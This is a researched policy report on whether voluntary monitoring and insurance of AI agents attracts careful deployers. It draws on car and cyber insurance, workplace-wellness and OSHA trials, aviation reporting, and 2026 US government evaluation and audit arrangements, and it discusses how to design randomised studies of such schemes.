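An AI insurer would have fewer customers than the car insurer, which had more than a million drivers and could check whether those with good scores later had fewer accidents. Suppose the AI insurer has 200 customers and 5% of them make a claim each year. That is 10 claims, or about two per group if it sorts customers into five groups by score. It could not tell from so few claims whether its best group was safer, so it would have little basis for a large discount. A smaller discount would attract fewer careful deployers.

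Close inspection can partly make up for limited data. Nuclear insurers had few plants to learn from, but Trout and colleagues report that in the 1970s the insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which later proved roughly right. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000. The insurers relied partly on engineers who inspected the plants. An AI insurer could inspect a bank's agents in the same way, but probably not a small shop's.

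AI losses can also be large and happen together. Car crashes are mostly independent of each other, but a fault in a popular model could affect thousands of deployers on the same day. Insuring more deployers does not average this risk away, so the insurer has to charge extra for it. In the trace paper's simulation, the share of tasks worth insuring without extra review fell from 100% to 51.5% as the charge for extreme losses rose from zero to the highest level tested.

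Whether the insurance attracts careful deployers depends on the terms of the contract. If all customers pay the same extra charge, it will make up most of a careful deployer's premium, and the deployer may decide that the cover is poor value. Trout and colleagues suggest excluding losses that start with a fault in the provider's model. The remaining losses would depend more on the deployer's own conduct, so careful deployers would have more reason to join.

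Because AI agents can change quickly, monitored insurance is probably less effective at attracting careful deployers. Someone who drives carefully in January will probably do so in June, but a developer can replace the model inside a shop's refund agent without the shop changing anything. Last year's clean logs are then a weaker guide to next year's premium, so a cautious deployer may stay out unless it retests its agent after every update. The scheme might therefore attract deployers that test well, even if their past records are ordinary.

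A car insurer already knows a driver's age and past accidents, so its ordinary price reflects much of the risk before any tracking begins. An AI insurer has poor loss records and knows far less about an applicant, so it charges very different deployers similar ordinary prices. Careful deployers therefore have more to gain from showing that they are careful. But without past claims, the insurer also doesn't know which patterns in the logs lead to losses, so it may give the discount to the wrong deployers.

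A company can also choose which of its agents to enrol. Suppose every shop has a refund agent with 2 incidents per million tasks and a sales agent with 12, and every shop enrols only the refund agent. The monitored agents would then have one-sixth the incident rate of the unmonitored ones, even though the shops are identical and monitoring has changed nothing. A company that wants cover more than a discount may instead insure the agent it worries about most.

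An insurer could prevent this by requiring customers to enrol every agent. Harbor, a start-up that combines monitoring with insurance, says it finds and lists all the agents a company runs, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). Nobody has published a test of how many it misses.

Most drivers have to buy liability insurance, so those who refuse tracking buy an ordinary policy, but a deployer can often go without AI insurance. If monitored policies are the only ones available, they may attract the deployers that most expect to make a claim.

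| Difference from car insurance | Likely effect on the selection of careful deployers |
|---|---|
| Fewer customers | Weaker, unless the insurer can inspect each one closely |
| Large losses that happen together | Unknown, because it depends on what the contract excludes |
| Rapidly changing systems | Weaker, though deployers that retest often may still join |
| Little known about each applicant | Stronger, because careful deployers overpay for ordinary cover |
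| No claims to show which logs predict losses | Weaker, because discounts may go to the wrong deployers |
| Companies can enrol only some agents | Stronger among agents if the reward is a discount, possibly reversed if it is cover |
| Deployers can go uninsured | Unknown, because both very safe and very risky deployers may behave differently from drivers |

### Did cyber insurers find careful customers or create them?

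Cyber insurance pays for losses from incidents such as data breaches and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money. Cyber insurers and AI insurers face some of the same problems, including fast-changing technology, shared suppliers and poor data.

Trout and colleagues argue that the better cyber insurers reduce losses. They point to the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Among the 20 largest groups selling cyber insurance in the US, the best-performing quarter of groups had loss ratios more than 20% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quarters of these groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged.

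This is weak evidence because the comparison groups insurers by their loss ratios and then compares those same loss ratios. The five luckiest of 20 equally skilled insurers would also have low loss ratios, and the gap between lucky and unlucky ones could grow in a year with more attacks. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers did best two years in a row, after adjusting for price. Even then, they might have chosen safer customers without making any of them safer.

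A German survey looks more promising. Trout and colleagues, citing a report by the insurer Allianz, say that cyber losses rose about 70% over four years among insured businesses and about 250% across the economy. If insured businesses had been safer all along, their losses could still have grown at the same rate as everyone else's. But premiums jumped in 2020 and 2021, and insurers now demand more security from their customers. If risky businesses lost their cover during those four years, insured losses would have grown more slowly without any business becoming more secure.

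Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard. That is plausible, since a business that needs insurance will often install what the insurer demands. But ransomware also gave businesses their own reasons to adopt the measure, and the article cites no study that separates the two effects. Trout and colleagues themselves think competition delayed the change, because insurers hesitate to make demands when customers can easily find cover elsewhere.

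Trout and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers doubt that cyber insurers improve security. One reason is that insurance can encourage crime, for instance if attackers expect insured companies to pay ransoms. The sceptical works Trout and colleagues cite include Josephine Wolff's 2022 book on cyber insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz question how much insurance can do for AI.

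Cyber insurers can spot some careless customers by scanning their internet-facing systems from outside, which takes minutes. An applicant therefore cannot hide an obvious weakness by giving wrong answers on the form. An AI insurer could likewise test a shop's public refund agent by sending it fake complaints, but it would still need the shop's cooperation to learn whether staff check large payments.

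### Policies on sale in 2026

AI insurance exists, but little of it clearly depends on monitoring. Trout and colleagues list specialised policies from AIUC, Armilla and Munich Re, with limits of up to $50 million. AIUC sells its insurance alongside its AIUC-1 standard, which requires fresh tests every quarter. Harbor, which announced $10 million in funding in October 2026, comes closer to continuous monitoring. It says it checks agents' decisions against the customer's own rules, blocks those that break them, and insures the remaining risk. Harbor has not published how many policies it has sold.

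Other insurers are adding AI cover without making monitoring a prominent condition. *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) reports that CFC, a specialist insurer, added it to an intellectual property policy in September 2026. Cowbell will start selling a policy for US businesses that use AI agents on January 1, 2027. The policy may cover unapproved payments and excessive bills caused by a failure to enforce spending limits, among other losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The article mentions no requirement to share logs or undergo tests. If there is none, the policy could appeal to the deployers that would do badly under monitoring.

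Many deployers also have some cover already, because older business policies don't mention AI and may therefore pay for its mistakes. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that such policies accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Even a careful deployer with this cover has little reason to pay for a monitored policy.

Insurers are now excluding AI from their ordinary policies. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude it, according to a news report that CSIS cites. The deployers that react first may be careful ones that read their contracts closely, or worried ones that expect to make a claim.

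No insurer appears to have published claims data comparing deployers that accepted monitoring with similar ones that refused. Harbor says that insurers lack the claims history even to price the risk of AI agents. If AIUC or Harbor later reported few claims, that would not show that monitoring attracts careful deployers, because the figures would cover only their own customers. Comparing the figures with Cowbell's would not show it either, because the policies may cover different losses and the companies may accept different kinds of customers.

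## How could anyone tell whether an AI monitoring programme works?

The surest way to tell whether a programme works is to offer membership to randomly chosen deployers, then compare harm in the offered and unoffered groups. Comparing members with non-members can be badly misleading. In a trial of a workplace health programme in Illinois, employees who joined had much lower medical bills than those who declined, yet the programme had no detectable effect on bills.

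### A health programme that healthier people joined

*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* describes a programme that Jones, Molitor and Reif created for the University of Illinois. They recruited 4,834 employees to the study and randomly chose 3,300 who could join the programme, leaving 1,534 who could not. Those who joined had a health screening and filled in a questionnaire about their habits, and could then take classes such as tai chi or weight management. They could earn up to $350 in the first year.

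Of the employees who got the offer, 56% completed the screening and questionnaire. In the 13 months before the study, these participants had spent $115 a month less on medical care than those who declined, a large gap given average monthly spending of $479. They had also used the campus gym more. But they had taken slightly more sick leave, and the programme attracted few people with either very high medical bills or none.

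| First-year outcome | Participants compared with those who declined | Effect on participants, from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | $137 a month lower | $18 a month higher |
| Campus gym visits | 3.5 more a year | 0.1 fewer a year |
| Ran in a local race | 5.9 percentage points more likely | 0.3 points more likely |
| Left their job | 8.0 points less likely | 2.2 points less likely |
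| Had ever had a health screening | 7.3 points more likely | 6.0 points more likely |

Only the effect on screening is statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants spent $137 a month less than those who declined, so comparing the two groups would have credited the programme with saving about $1,650 a year per participant, six times what it cost. Selection accounts for a gap of $155 a month, partly offset by the programme's own estimated effect, an increase of $18.

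Statistical adjustment did not solve the problem. Jones and colleagues adjusted for characteristics chosen from a long list, including earlier spending and survey answers, but participants still appeared to spend $104 less. Subtracting the earlier gap of $115 from the later gap of $137 leaves $22, which is much closer to the trial's result. Records from before people joined are therefore valuable, although this subtraction might not work as well elsewhere.

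The trial's estimate of $18 is imprecise, with a margin of error of about $155 either way. The adjusted estimate, an increase of $52 a month, is more precise and rules out a saving of $104 with 99% confidence. After 30 months there was still no significant effect on spending or health habits.

J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs on health* describes a second trial, which randomised whole worksites at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club. After 18 months, employees at the sites with the programme said they exercised more and managed their weight more actively, but they were no healthier and their health care cost no less. Members of an AI monitoring programme might likewise say they had become more careful without being any safer.

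### Offering monitoring by lottery

An insurer could run the same kind of trial by offering monitoring to a random half of its customers. In the first example, refund shops that join have 7 incidents per million tasks without monitoring and 5 with it, while other shops have 10. Suppose 40% of the shops offered monitoring accept it, shops without an offer cannot join, and every shop handles the same number of refunds.

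| Incidents per million tasks (invented) | Not offered monitoring | Offered monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Shops that would accept (40%) | 7 | 5 |
| Shops that would refuse (60%) | 10 | 10 |
| Average for the whole group | 8.8 | 8.0 |

The researcher cannot see the 7, because nobody knows which of the unoffered shops would have accepted. But the two averages are enough. The offer reduced incidents by 0.8 across the whole group, and only 40% of the group joined, so the effect on each joiner is:

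(8.8 − 8.0) / (0.40 − 0) = 2

Comparing members with the shops that refused would have given a difference of 5 incidents. With the lottery, the researcher can also calculate how many incidents would-be joiners have without monitoring. If refusers have 10 incidents and the unoffered average is 8.8, would-be joiners must have (8.8 − 0.6 × 10) / 0.4 = 7. Selection therefore accounts for 3 of the 5 incidents and monitoring for 2.

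The insurer often can't keep out shops that weren't offered membership, but it could open the scheme to everyone and give a randomly chosen half a discount. If the discount raises membership from 10% to 40%, the researcher divides the difference in outcomes between the two halves by 0.30 instead of 0.40. The result applies only to the 30% of shops that join because of the discount, called compliers. They may be less careful than the 10% that would join at full price and more careful than the 60% that refuse even with the discount. A bigger discount would recruit a different set of shops and could give a different result.

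The method assumes that no shop stays out because it received the offer. *Design-Based Estimation and Central Limit Theorems for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2024) warns that this assumption can fail if the invitation reveals something about the programme that some people dislike. A letter describing everything the insurer will read might do this. The method also assumes that the offer affects incidents only by getting shops to join. Suppose the insurer's letter lists common refund failures, and shops that refuse monitoring still use the list to cut their incidents from 10 to 9.8. The calculation then gives 2.3 instead of 2. If only 5% of shops had joined, the same improvement would have raised the answer to 5.8, because the researcher would be dividing by 0.05. A trial with low take-up therefore needs an invitation that says little beyond the offer itself.

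Researchers have done this calculation with real companies. Many offices of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, had longer lists of dangerous workplaces than they could inspect, so software chose some at random. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. Inspectors reached about 80% of the chosen workplaces, so an inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% / 0.8, or about 4%.

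But that calculation ignores inspections in the comparison group. By the end of the fourth year, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others. Dividing by the 50-point difference gives an effect of 6%. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) puts the effect at 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. Its sample and methods differ somewhat from those behind the 4%, so inspection rates probably explain only part of the gap between the 4% and 9% estimates. The workplaces had no choice about being inspected, so the lottery provides evidence about the effect of inspections but not about who would volunteer for them.

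### Staggered starts

Insurers may not want to deny customers a discount, but they could stagger the starting dates, since a new scheme can rarely take everyone at once. A scheme could accept 200 volunteers and draw lots for when each one starts, with 50 starting each quarter. A researcher would then compare the shops that have started with those still waiting.

This design measures the effect of monitoring on volunteers. All the shops applied, so differences between volunteers and refusers can't distort the result, but the design can't measure those differences either. The starting order has to be random. If the insurer begins with the shops whose records are tidiest, the shops monitored first will differ from those still waiting, which could bias the result.

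The waiting shops must also behave as they would have without the scheme. A shop that expects the insurer to start reading its logs in October may fix problems in September, making monitoring look less effective than it is, or postpone a fix until October, making it look more effective. Once the last group starts, no unmonitored shops remain for comparison, so the trial can't show whether the improvement lasts.

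### Before, during and after

A researcher could also follow the same shops before, during and after monitoring. If their incidents went from 7 to 5 and then back to 6, half the improvement lasted. Comparing each shop with itself removes permanent differences between shops, but it assumes that nothing else changed. That is a poor assumption for AI agents, because the developer may have replaced the model in the meantime. A shop outside the scheme that uses the same model would have received the same update, so it makes a good comparison. Comparing the changes in the two shops is the difference-in-differences method again, which assumes only that both would have followed the same trend without monitoring. The result is the effect on joiners that stay long enough to measure.

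Entry requirements can make a programme look effective when it isn't. OSHA runs a voluntary programme whose members must have below-average injury rates. The economist David Levine gave an example in his testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). He imagined that 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and that the methods do nothing. Two years later, some firms have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members' records then show a fall from average to below average. An AI certificate that requires a low incident rate would have the same problem. Researchers should therefore include every deployer that started preparing for the certificate, even those that never got it.

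If no comparison group is good enough, a researcher can at least calculate how strong a hidden difference between members and non-members would have to be to explain the gap in their incident rates. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives the formula RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), where RR is the ratio of the two groups' risks. If non-members have twice the incident rate of members, the result is about 3.4. A hidden trait, such as having a good compliance team, would then have to make an organisation at least 3.4 times as likely to join and reduce its risk by a similar factor. Those are strong effects, but not absurd ones for a compliance team.

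### Members that look harder

Monitoring changes how many incidents a deployer records, and random assignment doesn't correct for this. Suppose a shop makes 100 refund errors a year, and notices and records half of them. After joining the programme, it makes 80 and records 90% of them. Its errors fall by 20%, but its recorded errors rise by 44%, from 50 to 72. If a lottery decided which shops joined, the results would correctly show that monitoring caused the rise in recorded errors, but a careless reader would conclude that monitoring was harmful.

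This has happened with workplace injuries. Levine told Congress that very large US factories more than doubled their reported injury rates in the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. When he and his colleagues studied random inspections in California, they therefore used workers' compensation claims instead of the companies' injury logs. They compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected ones and found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

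The bias can also go the other way, because a company may hide injuries if it thinks a clean record will keep inspectors away. Johnson and colleagues had to use company records in their national study, so they counted only injuries that kept someone off work, which are harder to miss or hide. They also checked their results excluding workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping.

Non-joiners are a bigger problem, since they supply no logs. An insurer could require a little record-keeping from everyone who enters the lottery, as the Illinois researchers required a survey, but deployers that refused would be missing from the trial. In Illinois, employees who skipped the survey had higher medical spending than those who completed it, so the employees who entered the lottery were already a selected group.

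### Measuring harm without the deployer's help

Outcomes that someone else records in the same way for members and non-members are a better measure. Insurance claims are the obvious choice if both groups have the same cover. Filed claims are a better measure than paid claims, because an insurer can use a monitored shop's logs to refuse more of its claims. Even filed claims aren't perfect, because a monitored shop can prove its losses more easily, but may decide not to claim if its logs show that it broke a promise.

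Customer complaints cover harms that the shop doesn't pay for. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused may complain to a consumer agency or dispute the payment with their card company, whether or not the shop shares logs. Complaints miss customers who give up, but this matters less if customers give up equally often at shops that share logs and shops that don't.

Court cases are rarer and slower. Trout and colleagues point out that the number of lawsuits depends as much on how lawyers respond to AI as on how much harm it does. A large deployer is also a more attractive target for a lawsuit than a small one with the same error rate.

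Public incident databases cover both members and non-members, usually without their cooperation. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) traced 9,001 AI incidents from three databases to the companies that built or used the systems. Of the 1,901 incidents they could match to listed companies' financial filings, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. So the count would hardly change if members looked harder for errors. But these databases depend heavily on news coverage, so they are likely to miss small errors, such as a small shop wrongly refusing someone $40.

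A database count also doesn't separate how often AI causes harm from how much people use it and how often anyone reports the harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched one database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of cases rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025 because a few entries each summarised many cases. One of these entries drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A developer that publishes such a figure can appear to cause thousands of times more harm than one that doesn't.

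Testing from outside is probably the best option for public AI agents. Testers could buy goods from every shop in the trial, return them with prepared complaints, and check whether the agent decides correctly. They should not know which shops are monitored. They should make real purchases or get permission, since sending a shop false claims could be fraud. *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots* (2025) tested 106 public chatbots for accessibility, so testing agents at many organisations is practical.

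Researchers in Germany have combined outside tests with random assignment. For *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) scanned 1.3 million websites for a privacy fault and ran an experiment with 4,754 of them, telling randomly chosen owners about the fault. Of the owners who were told, 56.6% fixed it, compared with 9.2% of those who got no notice. The researchers could check every site themselves, so they didn't need owners to reply. A similar AI trial could offer monitoring to randomly chosen shops and then test every shop in the trial, including those that refused.

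Outside tests can't reach an agent that works only inside a company, and a shop that recognised the testers could treat them unusually well.

### Too few deployers and too few disasters

Even a well-designed trial may be too small to detect a real effect. Suppose an insurer offers monitoring to 1,000 shops and not to another 1,000, and 5% of unmonitored shops make a claim each year. If 40% accept the offer and monitoring cuts their claims by 30%, the offered group would make about 44 claims and the other group 50. Chance alone would often produce a difference that large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the insurer would need nearly 20,000 shops in each group.

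Most of that number is due to low take-up. If every shop in the offered group joined, the trial would need only about 2,800 shops per group. Drawing lots only among volunteers therefore requires far fewer shops to measure the effect of monitoring, but it provides no evidence about selection. The OSHA trial included 13,251 workplaces, and its 3% effect still narrowly missed statistical significance.

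It is easier to tell whether a programme works by measuring outcomes that occur often. If testers send 50 refund requests to each of 500 shops, they get 25,000 results within weeks, while the same shops might make 25 claims in a year. Results from the same shop tend to be similar, so these tests provide less information than 25,000 independent ones would. It's unclear how well small errors predict large losses. For example, electronic logs led truckers to obey the working-hours rules more often, but crashes did not fall.

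Disasters are too rare for any of these trials to measure whether monitoring prevents them. If 500 monitored deployers go two years without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000 deployers a year, at the 95% confidence level. If unmonitored deployers have one disaster per 1,000 a year, the trial can't show that monitoring helps. Adding deployers may not help much if they all use the same model, because they could fail together.

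A few huge losses can also distort the results. In Illinois, employees who got the offer spent $11 a month more than the control group in the first year, but $75 less over 30 months. Neither difference was statistically significant. When Jones and colleagues capped the most extreme bills, the estimates were $17 and $6 more, so a few very expensive patients had probably caused the swing. An AI insurer could cap losses in the same way, but its estimate would then give less weight to the largest losses, which it most wants to prevent.

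Randomising individual checks instead of companies would give more data. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomly adding checks while an agent works, such as having a person or another model verify its output, and estimating how each check changes the final result. A shop with 200,000 refunds a year could send a random 2% to a reviewer and have 4,000 checked cases to compare with the rest. That would show whether review prevents wrongful payments, but not whether the shop would keep paying for reviewers if no insurer were watching.

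## Which terms of entry change who joins?

A monitoring scheme is most likely to attract careful deployers if it pays for measured results or admits only those that have been verified to meet a standard. Rewards for simply joining and protection from penalties appeal at least as much to deployers with something to hide. When a scheme enrols deployers by default or the law requires monitoring, most take part, so membership reveals little about any one deployer. The evidence comes from drivers, pilots, factories and electricity customers, because nobody appears to have offered AI deployers different terms and compared who accepted.

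### Paying for membership or for results

Suppose an insurer takes $10,000 off the premium of any refund shop that shares its logs. The discount is worth as much to a careless shop as to a careful one. If the shop must also keep wrongful payments below 8 per million refunds, a large shop can expect to earn the discount if its rate is 5 but not if it is 15. The car insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied gave drivers one discount at sign-up for agreeing to be monitored and another at renewal for driving safely.

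Small shops are harder to reward for results, because their results depend mostly on luck. A shop that handles 100,000 refunds a year would earn this discount only in a year with no wrongful payments. A shop whose true rate is 15 wrongful payments per million refunds would earn it in about 22% of years, while one with a rate of 5 per million would miss it in 39% of years. (These figures are invented.) The insurer could instead send prepared complaints to small shops' agents and reward the shops for the agents' answers.

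The reward for joining can also be legal protection. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman want governments to license private organisations to test AI systems. A bill in Ohio would give developers that submit to such tests a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, so a court would assume they were careful unless the other side proved otherwise. (Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this approach.) The presumption is worth most to a company that expects lawsuits. If developers received it for taking the tests, whether or not they passed, careless developers might have more reason to sign up than careful ones.

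An entry standard avoids this problem but can shut out the deployers with the most room to improve. OSHA's voluntary programme, for example, admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates. A standard could instead require a safeguard that deployers can add, such as a $100 cap on refunds, so that a risky shop could still join.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Since 1976, US pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of errors and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had started collecting reports a year earlier, but it handed the job to NASA because pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA can't punish anyone, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

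Pilots who report a violation to NASA within ten days also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

Confidentiality and the penalty waiver probably attract different reports. Confidentiality encourages a pilot who wants others to learn from a mistake but fears embarrassment. The waiver appeals most to a pilot who strayed from the assigned altitude and suspects that a controller noticed. EPA's Audit Policy, which reduces fines for companies that report themselves, similarly attracted facilities that had recently faced enforcement pressure. NASA warns users of its database that the number of reports about a problem does not show how common the problem is.

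An AI scheme on this model would help deployers learn from each other's mistakes, but it would do little to distinguish careful deployers from careless ones. If a shop reports that its refund agent paid a fraudster $40,000, other shops can fix the same fault, but the shop's customers never hear about it. Reporting could also be harder than in aviation, because a pilot can report a mistake alone, while an employee who notices a faulty agent may need permission from a manager who would rather keep quiet.

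### Enrolment by default

An electricity company in Sacramento, California, ran a randomised trial comparing opt-in with opt-out enrolment. It invited some households to join a plan with higher prices at peak times, and enrolled others automatically but let them leave. The economist Meredith Fowlie and her colleagues found that about 20% of the invited households joined, while more than 90% of those enrolled automatically stayed. Volunteers cut their peak use by more per household, but automatic enrolment saved more electricity in total because many more households took part.

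The same could be true of AI monitoring. In the earlier example, monitoring the volunteers reduced total harm by only 2.4%. If members enrolled by default cause 80% of the harm and monitoring reduces their harm by 10%, total harm falls by 8%. Three developers supply most business deployments, so a default setting in their contracts could reach most deployers.

Companies may be less likely than households to accept a default passively, because they have lawyers who read contracts. Defaults also produce weaker consent, since a hospital might share sensitive logs for a year before anyone noticed the setting.

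### Access in return for monitoring

A developer could offer its most dangerous models only to deployers that accept monitoring. This would attract organisations that need the model, whether or not they are careful. Security companies and criminals both want a model that is good at finding software flaws, so the developer would have to check applicants as well as monitor them. But if the deployers that need these models could also do the most damage with them, monitoring would cover a large share of the possible harm.

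The nearest real case is a US government order of June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It provides for "trusted partners" to get early access to powerful models, partly to protect critical infrastructure, but doesn't specify whether they must share logs in return.

| Term of entry | Whom it would probably attract | Main cost | Real scheme |
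|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | Careful and careless deployers alike | Pays members that change nothing | The car insurer's sign-up discount |
| Reward for measured results | Deployers that are careful or can improve cheaply | Rewards luck, and neglects harms it doesn't measure | The same insurer's renewal discount |
| Entry standard | Deployers that already meet it or can do so cheaply | May exclude the riskiest | OSHA's voluntary programme |
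| Confidentiality | Deployers that fear lawsuits or exposure | Customers learn little about any one member | NASA's reporting system |
| Protection from penalties | Deployers that expect someone to catch them | Weaker deterrence | The FAA's waiver, EPA's Audit Policy |
| Enrolment by default | Nearly everyone without a strong objection | Weaker consent | Sacramento's electricity prices |
| Access to restricted models | Deployers that need the model | Needs checks on applicants | Early access for trusted partners, with no published monitoring terms |
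| Legal minimum | Everyone the law covers, apart from evaders | Weighs most on small companies | Electronic logs for truckers |

### Should the law require monitoring?

Voluntary schemes can start quickly. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord with the White House. It calls for internal controls on advanced models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties, but President Trump called it morally binding. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Congress would probably have taken much longer to pass a law with similar terms.

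Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no set deadline. Hadfield and Freedman add that self-regulation can weaken support for binding rules by giving the appearance of accountability.

Another argument for voluntary schemes is that nobody yet knows what a good AI audit looks like. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, collected comments for *Required Evaluations* (2024), several industry groups said mandatory audits would be premature because mature standards don't exist. A voluntary scheme would let auditors try different tests before lawmakers choose one.

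But auditors would then learn only from the companies that join. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI says that voluntary incident reports "have proven insufficient" and wants mandatory reporting, with the power to investigate serious cases. US aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Operators must notify federal investigators of accidents, which are hard to hide, while NASA collects voluntary reports of near misses that nobody else may have seen.

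Voluntary schemes can also reward careful companies by letting them stand out. A certificate that every refund shop must hold no longer helps customers choose between shops. A law could preserve the reward by requiring every shop to publish a score. Careful shops might then gain more than under a voluntary scheme, because customers could compare them with careless ones.

The main argument for a mandate is that it reaches companies that would never volunteer. One commenter, Protofect, told NTIA that companies have few incentives to get external audits unless the law, their clients or their partners demand them. Another, Farley, thought the market would probably encourage lax audits, if it had any effect at all. Both are opinions, but the Gujarat experiment supports Farley's. Supporters of voluntary schemes can reply that a mandate doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Few New York employers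 published the hiring software audits that a city law requires, and some truckers drove less safely after electronic logs became compulsory.

A mandate also stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones by skipping audits. But the same audit fee is a heavier burden for a small company. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". A $200,000 audit would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company with sales of $1 billion and 10% of the revenue of one with sales of $2 million. Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, replied that audits cost little compared with developing an AI system. That is a good answer for developers, but a shop that rents an agent to handle refunds has no development budget.

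NTIA supported requiring independent evaluations "where warranted". It relayed suggestions for keeping them affordable, such as letting auditors run specific queries on a company's data without obtaining all of it. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft federal bill from Rep. Obernolte's office, includes a section on independent audits but is not law.

### A voluntary framework that is hard to refuse

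The June 2026 order also asks AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. An earlier version asked for 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order requires appropriate confidentiality and intellectual property protection, and says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

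According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a developer that joins can work more closely with security agencies but may face more probing questions about how it built and tested its models. Some developers might reasonably decline on those terms.

Declining to join soon looked risky. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, which returned on July 1. Two weeks after the withdrawal, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said such arrangements should not become the normal way to release models. The administration approved a wider launch in July.

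The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic and a request from the government now carries a threat. Commentary from elsewhere on the political spectrum agrees, including the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Just Security points out that a formal licensing system would need legal authority that the order does not invoke. Informal pressure could have much the same effect without that authority.

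This argument depends partly on guesses about motives. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, given the model's hacking abilities. Both interventions also happened before the government had finished the framework, so they don't reveal its terms. Still, a developer can worry that refusing could delay its next launch, even without knowing the government's motives.

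The White House has apparently not published its framework for evaluating AI models, so outsiders don't know which models it covers, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. A nonprofit sued for the documents, and on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. They include a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

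Developers may also wonder who will see what they share. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently told to report informally to a White House office. In aviation, by contrast, pilots' reports were moved away from the regulator to NASA.

Pressure to join makes membership a weaker sign that a developer is careful. In an invented example, half of all developers are careful, and 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones would join a scheme they could freely refuse. Then 80% of members would be careful. If pressure raises those rates to 98% and 90%, only 52% of members are careful, barely more than the 50% among all developers. The few that still refuse might be careless, or they might object to the terms or distrust the administration. However, pressure also lets the government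 examine far more of the careless developers' models.

### Punishing only broken promises

A scheme could also make joining voluntary but penalise companies that join and then break their commitments. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two AI developers. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

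In their main example, *s* is 1.5. Two careless developers finish in two thirds of the time, so they earn the prize 1.5 times as fast if nothing goes wrong. Ignoring the small cost of precautions, they do better than two careful developers unless the chance of disaster exceeds

1 − 1/*s* = 33%

But a careless developer also beats a careful rival to the prize. Developers therefore tend to keep skipping precautions until the chance of disaster exceeds

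1 − 1/(3*s*) = 78%

Between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if they were all careful, but competition makes them careless.

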